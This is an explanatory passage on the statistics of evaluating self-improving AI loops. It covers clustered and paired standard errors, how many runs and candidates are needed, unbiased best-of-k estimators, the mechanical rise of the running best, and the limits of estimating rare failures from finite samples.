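The clustered standard error corrects for this. In Miller's version, the analyst multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every pair of scores from the same prompt, adds up the products and divides by the squared number of scores. Adding the result to the square of the naive standard error gives the square of the clustered one. If scores for the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When every prompt has the same number of candidates, the analyst can get practically the same answer by averaging the scores within each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of the M prompt averages by √M. With only 20 prompts, a 95 per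 cent interval should extend 2.09 standard errors each way rather than 1.96, because 20 numbers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The size of the correction varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller (2024) measured the threefold difference on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

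### Comparing rounds prompt by prompt

Differences in difficulty matter much less when two rounds use the same prompts. The analyst subtracts each prompt's round 1 average from its round 8 average, then calculates the mean and standard error of the 20 differences. A hard prompt lowers both averages equally, so its difficulty cancels. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.354 when the rounds are treated as unrelated and 0.158 when they are paired, the same as if all prompts were equally hard.

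Miller recommends pairing for comparisons between models too. For two models whose question scores have a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling noise, he says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his own formula gives a half. The error carries over to his sample-size example, where he calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. With the corrected variance, it takes about 727.

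Pairing cannot remove differences in how much each prompt improves. A loop may learn to write better essays about history and no better essays about chemistry. If D is the variance of the true change between prompts, then

variance of the difference = D/M + 2 × (C + E/J)/(M × K)

With a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, D is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0125 + 0.025 = 0.0375, so the standard error rises from 0.158 to 0.194. Adding candidates per prompt cannot bring it below √0.0125, or 0.112. Doubling the candidates per prompt to 16 lowers it to 0.158, while generating the same number of extra candidates from 20 new prompts lowers it to 0.137.

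An error bar of 0.158 is correct for the claim "the outputs improved on these 20 prompts", but the claim "the outputs improve on prompts like these" requires the extra term, which raises it to 0.194. Papers don't always make clear which claim they are making. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of self-improving research agents, gives one agent's score as 0.5053 ± 0.0058 before it evolved and 0.5090 ± 0.0035 after. These standard errors cover repeated test runs on a fixed set of tasks. The gain is only about half its standard error, so it would not count as significant even for those tasks, and a claim about other tasks would need wider error bars.

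*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method that also describes a fixed set of questions. It estimates how likely a model is to get each possible score on each question, and it avoids the overly narrow intervals that the usual formulas can produce in small samples. It accepts graded scores as well as right-or-wrong ones, but its default prior is a poor fit for the running example. On a scale from 0 to 10, the prior is equivalent to adding eleven scores per prompt, one at each value. With only eight real scores per prompt, it would shrink a rise of 0.25 points to about 0.11, though the order of the rounds would stay the same.

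Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. In the base case, the 95 per cent intervals of two rounds stop overlapping at a difference of 0.44 points, but a difference of 0.31 is enough for significance in the ordinary test.

### What extra candidates can gain

Miller's limit of two thirds on the variance that repeated answers can remove applies to his example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the general version. They treat each prompt as having its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². With n prompts and k answers to each, the variance of the benchmark score is

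(μ − μ² − σ²)/(n × k) + σ²/n

Only the first term shrinks as k grows. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then μ = 1/2 and σ² = 1/12, which reproduces Miller's limit.

They then generated 50 answers per prompt with four open models, and the gains in precision differed widely between benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, the standard error fell from 1.82 points with one deterministic answer per prompt to 0.98 with 50 sampled answers, which cut the variance by about 70 per cent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, it fell from 1.92 to 1.64, which cut the variance by less than 30 per cent. The models are old, but the reason for the difference applies to newer ones too. Resampling helps most when a model gets the same prompt right on some attempts and wrong on others.

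*L2-Bench* attributes 85 to 92 per cent of the variance in its scores to differences between tasks and concludes that three answers per task are enough. That is reasonable for scoring a single model but would be a poor guide for comparing two rounds on the same prompts. Pairing results by prompt removes much of the variance between tasks but leaves the variance within tasks, which extra candidates reduce.

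Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, unless the experimenter wants to study the low temperature itself. In one of his examples, a model that is right on each true-or-false question with some probability between 0 and 1 becomes always right or always wrong on each question at temperature 0, and the variance between questions triples. Temperature 0 also doesn't make results repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per setting on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench-Verified, and in one case scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent.

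### How many candidates a given rise requires

To detect a rise with 80 per cent power at the two-sided 5 per cent level, its true size must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the rise is the same on every prompt, this gives

candidates per round = 2 × 2.80² × (C + E/J) / rise²

Detecting a rise of 0.25 points with one rating per candidate requires about 500 candidates per round, or 25 for each of the 20 prompts. The running example has 160. With three ratings per candidate, the reliability of each score rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the requirement drops to about 335 candidates, but the total number of ratings doubles to about 1,005.

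The calculation assumes that candidates for the same prompt are independent, that both rounds have the same variances and equally severe annotators, and that the experimenter chose the two rounds before seeing any scores. The variances usually come from a small pilot. If the true standard deviation is 20 per cent higher than the pilot estimate, the experiment needs 44 per cent more candidates.

The assumption of an equal rise on every prompt is the riskiest. If the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the claim extends to new prompts, 80 per cent power requires a standard error of 0.089. With 20 prompts the standard error can't fall below 0.112, so power stays at about 60 per cent or less however many candidates the model generates. The experiment needs more prompts:

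| Candidates per prompt | Prompts needed | Candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 534 | 534 |
| 2 | 283 | 566 |
| 4 | 157 | 628 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

Generating one candidate per prompt requires the fewest candidates in total, but it takes 534 suitable prompts, which few projects have, and a loop that selects among candidates needs several per prompt. Generating four per prompt requires only 18 per cent more candidates and less than a third as many prompts.

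### One run supports a claim about one run

A large enough sample from rounds 1 and 8 can show that outputs improved in one run, but not that the procedure tends to improve them. A second run from the same start would generate and keep different candidates, and so end with different outputs.

Suppose the true gain in the running example averages 0.25 points across all possible runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. About one run in five would then make the outputs worse. An experimenter who got one of those runs could measure the decline as precisely as they liked and still draw the wrong conclusion about the method. Detecting the average gain with 80 per cent power would take about 17 runs, each with the usual 160 candidates in rounds 1 and 8. Scoring four times as many candidates in each run would only reduce the number of runs needed to about 14. If all the runs use the same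 20 prompts, adding more runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

A *run* therefore has to mean the whole loop. *MetaShare* (2026), a paper on agents that improve collectively, defines a run as a complete evolutionary trajectory from the same initial agent, not a second evaluation of one trajectory, and uses five runs per configuration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with too few runs to estimate how much each method's results vary. A significance test correctly described the difference between the two observed runs, but it could not establish that the two methods differed.

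Small accidents early in a run can have lasting effects. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them in later ones. When a map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with a geometric formula instead. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method in its notes. The earlier in a run that happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

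### How much runs differ

Ye and colleagues ran two such note-taking methods three times each on three benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was higher than for an agent without notes in 17 of 24 cases. On the 180 tasks about GitLab, a site for sharing code, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the two methods. Individual cases mean little with so few runs, because two sets of three runs with the same true spread will show standard deviations that differ by a factor of two or more about 40 per cent of the time. The largest gap, 10 points, is also from a group of only 48 tasks, so it amounts to five tasks. The overall pattern is more convincing, though the 24 cases are not independent because the two methods share a baseline.

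Over three runs on the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank gained an average of 1.5 points (p = 0.23) with tasks in the default order, which starts with easier ones. With the tasks shuffled, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without notes. More runs in the default order could not have revealed this, because repeated runs only show the effect of things that change between them.

Part of the variation between runs is ordinary evaluation noise. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents did not improve themselves, yet the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Such gaps are hard to compare across papers because they widen with the number of runs, so papers should report the standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the average gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap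 of 18.3 points for Llama 3 8B on HumanEval, but that was over 128 runs, and the standard deviation was only 3.6 points.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separated evaluation noise from variation between runs. They took seven methods that evolve an agent's prompts, notes or code, repeated most of them eight times per setting, and evaluated each final product 8 or 16 times. They estimated the evaluation noise from the differences between evaluations of the same product. To get the variance between runs, they calculated the variance of the runs' average scores and subtracted the part due to evaluation noise. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points for evaluation noise and 0 to 12.3 points for true quality between runs.

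A claim about one evolved prompt has to allow only for the evaluation noise. A claim that one method beats another has to allow for both. Zeng and colleagues calculated how many runs of each method would detect a difference of 3.4 points with 80 per cent power:

| Benchmark | Runs per method, one evaluation each | Runs per method, many evaluations each |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 |
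| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 23 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation is evaluation noise, so repeated evaluation can remove most of it. On ALFWorld, the runs differ more, and nine are necessary even with perfect measurement. The smallest figures are too low because the formula treats the variances as known, and a single run per method gives no information about the variance between runs.

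The 3.4-point difference is the median lead that nine papers in this field reported over their strongest competitor, across 171 comparisons. None of those results had an error bar, and only six were averages over more than one run.

A short pilot can understate the variation between runs, since all runs start from the same place and drift apart later. In two of the methods, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 to 5 points by the final round on the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks used for selection. On the 53 held-out tasks, it was 1.5 points or less in three of four settings for those methods, so the drift may be partly specific to the selection tasks.

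Other experiments found steadier results. *RRSI* (2026), which evolves the software around an agent, repeated every evolution run once. The two runs differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 on the other eight sets of tasks, less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Two runs give a rough estimate of spread, but nine small differences are decent evidence that the procedure is stable. *M⋆* (2026), which evolves memory systems for agents, reports five runs on each of three benchmarks, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline. It calls these results stable because the standard deviation was at most 10 per cent of the mean. On the LoCoMo benchmark, however, the standard deviation was 0.042 and the lead over the baseline was only 0.048. With that spread, about one run in eight should fall below the baseline, and one of the five did.

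There is no standard number of runs because the number needed depends heavily on the comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on its coding task, detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and distinguishing between agents that use the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. The gain over the starting code was far larger than either of those differences, so showing that a loop improves on its starting point will often take fewer runs than showing that it beats another loop.

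### The fewest runs a test can use

The sign test needs very few assumptions. The experimenter counts how many runs ended with a higher average than they started with. If the loop has no effect and the scoring is fair, each run is as likely to fall as to rise, so the chance that all five of five runs rise is (1/2)⁵, or 0.031. This is a one-sided p-value, which is appropriate only if the experimenter decided in advance that a fall would not count as a finding. The two-sided value is 0.062, so getting below 0.05 on a two-sided test takes at least six runs, and with exactly six, all must move in the same direction. With three or four runs, neither p-value can reach 0.05, even if every run rises.

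These are minimums, and they require the average to rise in every run. To allow one exception, a one-sided test needs eight runs (p = 0.035) and a two-sided test needs nine (p = 0.039). Power is also low. With an average gain of 0.25 points and a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the measured average would rise in about 77 per cent of runs, so it would rise in all six of six runs only about one time in five.

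A t-test also uses the size of each gain, but it assumes that gains are roughly normally distributed. It can reach significance with three runs, but only if the average gain is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs. The required ratio falls to 1.24 with five runs and 0.72 with ten.

Neither test can correct for a biased measure such as the running best, which would rise in nearly every run even if the loop did nothing. A frozen control, in which the model stays the same, can show whether scores rise anyway.

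## Best reward: how it depends on the number of candidates

The best score in a round rises with the number of candidates, even if the generator does not improve. To isolate this effect, suppose the annotators in the running example make no errors, so each score is the candidate's true reward, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Rating noise inflates the best score further, so the figures here are lower than the 7.0 and 8.3 in the earlier table.

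### The distribution of the maximum

The best of K candidates scores x or less only if all K of them do. If the candidates are independent and each has a probability F(x) of scoring x or less, then

probability that the best score is x or less = F(x)^K

In the example, a single candidate has a 97.7 per cent chance of scoring below 7. The chance that all eight candidates for a prompt score below 7 is 0.977⁸, or 83 per cent, so the best one exceeds 7 on about one prompt in six. With 64 candidates, the best one exceeds 7 on about three prompts in four.

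The average of this distribution is the expected maximum. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses the formula to prove that the expected best of two or more scores is always higher than the expected single score, unless the scores never vary. For normally distributed rewards, the expected maximum is the average plus g(K) standard deviations, where g(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. (The notation comes from de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*.)

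| Candidates (K) | Expected maximum, g(K) | Standard deviation of the maximum | Expected best reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 6.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 6.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 6.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 7.34 |

Best rewards are therefore comparable only at equal numbers of candidates. Doubling K from 8 to 16 halfway through a run immediately raises the expected best reward by about a third of a point. The number of candidates can also change unintentionally. If only five of eight generated programs run in the first round and all eight run in the last, the expected best rises by 0.26 points even if the working programs are no better than before. Fewer crashes are a real improvement, but a graph of best reward would seem to show that the working programs themselves had improved.

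Win-rate comparisons have the same problem. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the best of n outputs beats a single new output from the same model with probability at most n/(n + 1). When ties are impossible, the probability is exactly n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best. So even if a loop had learned nothing, comparing the best of its 64 candidates with one output from the starting model would give a win rate of about 98 per cent.

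Even when K is equal, a higher best reward may mean that the candidates are better on average or that they vary more. If the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.25 and the average stayed at 5, the expected best of eight would rise from 6.42 to 6.78.

### The running best of an unchanged generator

After t rounds, the running best for a prompt is the maximum of 8t candidates. In the example, it averages 6.42 after one round, then 6.77, 6.95, 7.07, 7.16, 7.23, 7.29, and 7.34 after eight. This gain of 0.92 points comes entirely from the growing number of candidates, since the best of each round's eight candidates still averages 6.42. Averaged over 20 prompts, the gain is more than five standard errors, so it would easily pass a standard significance test.

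An experimenter can avoid the problem by plotting the best of eight from each round separately. If the running best matters because the loop will eventually deliver its top output, the graph needs a second line showing the best reward an unchanged generator would have reached with the same number of candidates. Sampling from a frozen copy of the generator as a control provides that line without assuming anything about the shape of the reward distribution.

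### Estimating the best of k from n candidates

When rounds have different numbers of candidates, the experimenter can choose one number k and estimate the expected best score among k candidates in each round. The estimator averages the best scores from all possible subsets of k candidates. It is unbiased because each subset is a fair sample of k candidates.

Suppose a prompt has four candidates with scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and k = 2. The six pairs have maxima of 5, 6, 8, 6, 8 and 8, which average 6.83. When n is large, we can compute this average without listing the subsets. If the scores are in ascending order, the j-th score is the best in C(j − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Its weight in the average is therefore C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k). In the example the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

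Resampling with replacement gives a lower figure of 6.50, the average maximum across the 16 possible ordered pairs. Four of these pairs contain the same candidate twice, so their "best of two" is a single score, and they average 5.5, compared with 6.83 for the other twelve.

For right-or-wrong answers, the best of k is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is pass@k, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the unbiased estimator for this case. With c right answers among n,

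pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of eight answers are right, the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is 0.79. Using the observed success rate of 0.25 in 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues found that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@4.

### The dispute over bias

Researchers have disagreed about whether the unbiased estimator is better. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) objected to reporting the best result of a search over model settings without the number of settings tried, because that number could decide which method looked better. In one text-classification task, logistic regression had a higher expected best accuracy than a neural network with up to 10 trials, but a lower one with more. They proposed reporting the expected best for every number of trials up to the number run. Their estimator replaces F in the formula for the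 maximum with the observed distribution of scores, which amounts to resampling with replacement.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimator is too low on average whenever k is greater than 1 and scores vary, and proposes the average over subsets instead. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 trials per model, the average biased estimate was higher for the worse of two neural networks.

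Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted the proof in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* but replied that the unbiased estimates vary more. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the biased estimator had the lowest mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased estimator picked the wrong one more often. They therefore still recommended the biased estimator. In the classifier comparison, k equaled n, which is the hardest case for the unbiased estimator because there is only one subset and the estimate is the observed maximum.

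Both sides are right about different situations, and a reward experiment usually resembles the one Tang and colleagues had in mind. In the running example, with eight candidates and k = 8, resampling with replacement gives 6.18 on average instead of 6.42. For a single prompt, its root mean squared error is still slightly smaller than the unbiased estimator's, at 0.56 points against 0.61. But averaging over 20 prompts reduces the random error and not the bias, so the root mean squared error becomes 0.27 for resampling with replacement and 0.14 for the unbiased estimator.

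The bias cancels in the difference between two rounds with the same n, k and spread of scores. For that comparison, the biased estimator is a little more precise. If n differs between rounds, the bias differs too and can look like a trend, so the unbiased estimator is the safer default.

### Why the best is harder to measure than the average

The average of eight candidates has a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.35 points, while the maximum of eight has a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The average varies less because high and low scores offset each other, whereas a single unusually high score sets the maximum.

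Over 20 prompts, the standard errors are 0.08 for the average reward and 0.14 for the best of eight. The best reward would need about 60 prompts to match the precision that the average reaches with 20. If a loop improves all candidates by the same amount, both figures rise equally, and detecting the rise takes far fewer prompts with the average. The best reward is worth the extra prompts when the loop may be producing occasional excellent outputs that hardly affect the average.

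The difference can be more extreme with right-or-wrong scores. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance for one problem with success probability p and n attempts as p(1 − p)/n for the success rate and (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ for pass@n. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.11 for the success rate and 0.50 for pass@8. If the model solves the problem half the time, the success rate has the larger standard deviation, since at least one of eight attempts almost always succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the variance of pass@k for values of k between 1 and n.

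Hariri and colleagues found that such noise makes rankings by pass@k unstable. They ranked eleven models on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with up to 80 attempts per problem. Rankings by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts and rankings by pass@k after about 70. On two sets of AIME problems, the pass@k rankings often never settled. These results probably overstate the instability of pass@k rankings, because they were judged by whether they matched the ranking by average accuracy. A model with varied answers can rank higher on pass@8 than on average accuracy, and more attempts would not remove that disagreement.

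### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

The bootstrap is a common way to get a confidence interval without a formula. The analyst draws n scores with replacement from the n observed ones, recalculates the statistic, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. The method works well for averages but poorly for a maximum.

A resampled maximum cannot exceed the observed one. With eight scores, it equals the observed maximum 66 per cent of the time, so the upper end of the interval is always the observed maximum. In the running example, the best of eight candidates for a single prompt scores below its expected value of 6.42 in about 53 per cent of samples. The whole interval then lies below 6.42, so a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the expected value less than half the time.

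Using k smaller than n only partly reduces the problem. Tang and colleagues simulated searches with 50 trials and bootstrapped the expected best of k. By k = 20, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

With many prompts, an experimenter can calculate the standard error from one best-of-k estimate per prompt, as for prompt averages. The usual confidence interval then works reasonably well, and so does a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, if there are a reasonable number of them. An experimenter with only one prompt needs several independent batches of candidates or has to assume a shape for the distribution.

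### When extrapolation to more candidates is justified

None of these estimators works for k greater than n, and *Show Your Work* explicitly makes no claim beyond the number of trials actually run. Going further requires an assumption about the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how often very high scores occur. Three distributions with the same average of 5 and standard deviation of 1 show how much depends on it:

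| Distribution of true reward | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 6.35 | 6.68 | 6.73 |
| Normal | 6.42 | 7.34 | 8.24 |
| Exponential (a long upper tail) | 6.72 | 8.74 | 11.49 |

With eight candidates, the three are within 0.4 points of each other. With 1,000, they differ by almost 5 points, and the last figure is outside the 10-point scale. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives separate laws for how fast best-of-N sampling approaches perfect accuracy with bounded, thin and heavy tails.

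*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) assumes that the upper tail of the reward distribution is normal and makes no assumption about the rest. Its method takes the highest-scoring fraction of a small sample, finds the normal distribution whose tail has the same average and variance, and predicts the best of N as that distribution's average plus g(N) standard deviations. The paper supports the assumption with histograms of 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem, which were irregular in the body but close to normal in the tail. Those rewards came from an automatic reward model with a continuous scale. The assumption would not hold for human ratings that pile up at 9 and 10.

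Even if rewards really are normal, sampling error is large when the experimenter estimates the average and standard deviation from eight candidates for one prompt. The predicted best of 64 is then typically off by about 0.7 points, which is most of the 0.92-point gain it is meant to predict. Averaging the predictions over 20 prompts reduces the random error to about 0.16. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* instead uses rewards from other prompts to fit a regression that predicts how high the best of a first batch ranks in its prompt's full distribution, and from this it calculates the expected gain from a second batch.

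*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from special cases, no matter how many problems are tested. Suppose a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them. It may have a 50 per cent chance on every problem, which would make pass@2 75 per cent, or it may always solve half the problems and never solve the others, which would make pass@2 50 per cent. A million problems with one attempt each would not distinguish these cases, but a second attempt at each problem would.

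Singh and Singh measured the size of this ambiguity on public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with an evaluation that had 16 attempts per problem and no other sampling error. For four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest rate in the range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for two models on the MATH benchmark shrank to about 3 per cent.

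Forecasts therefore rely on a model of how difficulty varies. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and they allocate more attempts to the problems that seem hardest. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the usual method, a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales, which often predicted pass rates above 100 per cent. Singh and Singh found that a forecast of the same type understated the remaining failures on one benchmark, GSM8K, by a factor of at least 85. The true failure rate there was only about 0.2 per cent, almost entirely from one problem out of 127, so the error had little effect on the forecast pass rate. It matters much more to someone who needs to know how often the system still fails.

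Extrapolating from 8 candidates to 16 or 32 is reasonable if there are many prompts and the experimenter has checked the prediction against a larger sample on a few of them. A forecast for 1,000 candidates depends mostly on the assumed tail of the reward distribution. Estimates of rare bad outputs have the same problem. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as self-reflection. Data from round 1 therefore cannot predict what a loop with feedback will achieve, but they can provide an estimate of the best reward the unchanged generator would have reached with the same number of candidates.

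### The effective number of candidates

The table of expected maxima assumes independent candidates with a continuous range of scores. Some models produce only a few different outputs for a prompt, so extra candidates repeat earlier ones. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs. Ten candidates include the better one 99.9 per cent of the time, so an eleventh adds almost nothing.

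Candidates with different wording can also share strengths and weaknesses, for example because they are all rewrites of one draft. Suppose half the variance in true reward comes from the draft, so that the eight candidates have a correlation of 0.5. Only the other half varies between candidates, so the expected maximum falls from g(8) to √(1 − 0.5) × g(8), or 1.01, standard deviations above the mean. The expected best reward is then 6.01 rather than 6.42. This is slightly less than four independent candidates would give, so the effective number of candidates is just under four.

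This number depends on whether the statistic is the average or the maximum. For the average, the formula used earlier for votes gives 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8. A shared draft shifts all the candidates together, which lowers the number more for the average than for the maximum.

Similarity between candidates also makes the mechanical rise of the running best smaller, but does not eliminate it. If all 64 candidates in the example were rewrites of the same draft, they would behave like about 13 independent ones, and the running best would rise from 6.01 to 6.66. Asking the model for more varied outputs halfway through a run can make the rise larger. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0 while the average reward and overall spread stayed the same, the best of eight would gain 0.41 points.

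In practice the effective number can be very small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts on three text-classification tasks with two small language models. It estimated the effective number first by counting the independent patterns of variation in the record of which candidate got which question right. It then calculated how many independent candidates would produce the observed gap between the winner's score during selection and its accuracy on new questions. By both methods, the pools behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates.

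Such a low number is plausible, since the expected maximum of 100 candidates with a correlation of 0.9 is 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than for three independent candidates. But the preprint measures whether candidates get the same questions right, which mainly reflects how far luck with the questions can separate them. The effective number of candidates could be different for differences in true quality.

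The preprint also reports that candidates written by a language model were far less diverse than hand-written prompts or paraphrases. The effective number of candidates was 2 to 4 per cent of the actual number for the model-written group and 14 to 24 per cent for the other two. Part of this difference may come from group size, because the effective number cannot fall below 1 and so a small group cannot have a very low percentage. With a correlation of 0.9 in both cases, the first method would give 12 per cent for a group of ten and 1.5 per cent for a group of eighty. The lowest reported figure, 1.7 per cent, is possible only in a group of at least 59 candidates, so the other two groups together have at most 52. Comparing random subsets of equal size would show whether the model-written prompts really were more alike.

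## Worst reward: what a finite sample can and cannot show

A reported worst reward is subject to two opposite errors. A small sample usually misses the generator's rare bad outputs, which makes the generator look safer than it is. Rating noise makes the lowest-scored candidate look worse than it is, because that candidate tends to be both poor and harshly rated.

In the running example, the lowest of eight scores averages 3.0, but the candidate that received it has an average true reward of 4.0. Even the lowest true reward among the eight averages 3.6. Suppose that one output in 100 is a disaster with a true reward of 0, such as a program that deletes the user's files. On 92 per cent of prompts, none of the eight candidates would be a disaster. Rating the same candidates more times would reduce the effect of noise, but finding rare failures requires generating more candidates.

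Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests that received only harmless answers would still have at least one false alarm. Its error rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

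### How many draws it takes to see a rare failure

If failures occur at a rate p and the draws are independent, then

probability of at least one failure in n draws = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 100 outputs appears in 64 draws with a probability of only 47 per cent, and in the 160 candidates of one round with a probability of 80 per cent. Solving for n gives the number of draws needed for a chosen probability c:

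n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

In *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*, Noori, Valiante and colleagues (2026) use this formula to calculate how many times to rerun an optimizer that succeeds only occasionally. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, 299 draws are needed if the failure rate is one in 100, and 2,995 if it is one in 1,000.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. If the failure rate is p, a sample of n candidates contains no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the limit is about 3/n. A round of 160 candidates with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.9 per cent.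 A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Pooling all 1,280 candidates of a clean run gives a limit of 0.23 per cent, but this applies only to the average failure rate over the run, and the loop is meant to change the generator between rounds. Shared prompts cause a worse problem. If some prompts always trigger a failure and the others never do, 160 candidates from 20 prompts count as only 20 draws, and the limit on the share of prompts that trigger failures is 14 per cent. These limits also assume that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

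Small failure counts rarely establish improvement. With 160 candidates in each round, three failures in round 1 and none in round 8 give a two-sided p-value of 0.25 in an exact test. If round 8 has no failures, the difference is significant at the 5% level only when round 1 has at least six.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes a particular harmful answer 100 times likelier, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the draws. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it estimates the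 failure rate for one prompt at a time. Rates for similar prompts can differ greatly. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million, but the most dangerous of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 1.4 in 1,000.

### Targets that a sample can estimate

Estimating a generator's worst possible reward from a sample requires strong assumptions. A low percentile, the average of the worst 5 per cent, or the rate below a stated threshold is a better target, because its meaning does not depend on how many candidates the experimenter drew.

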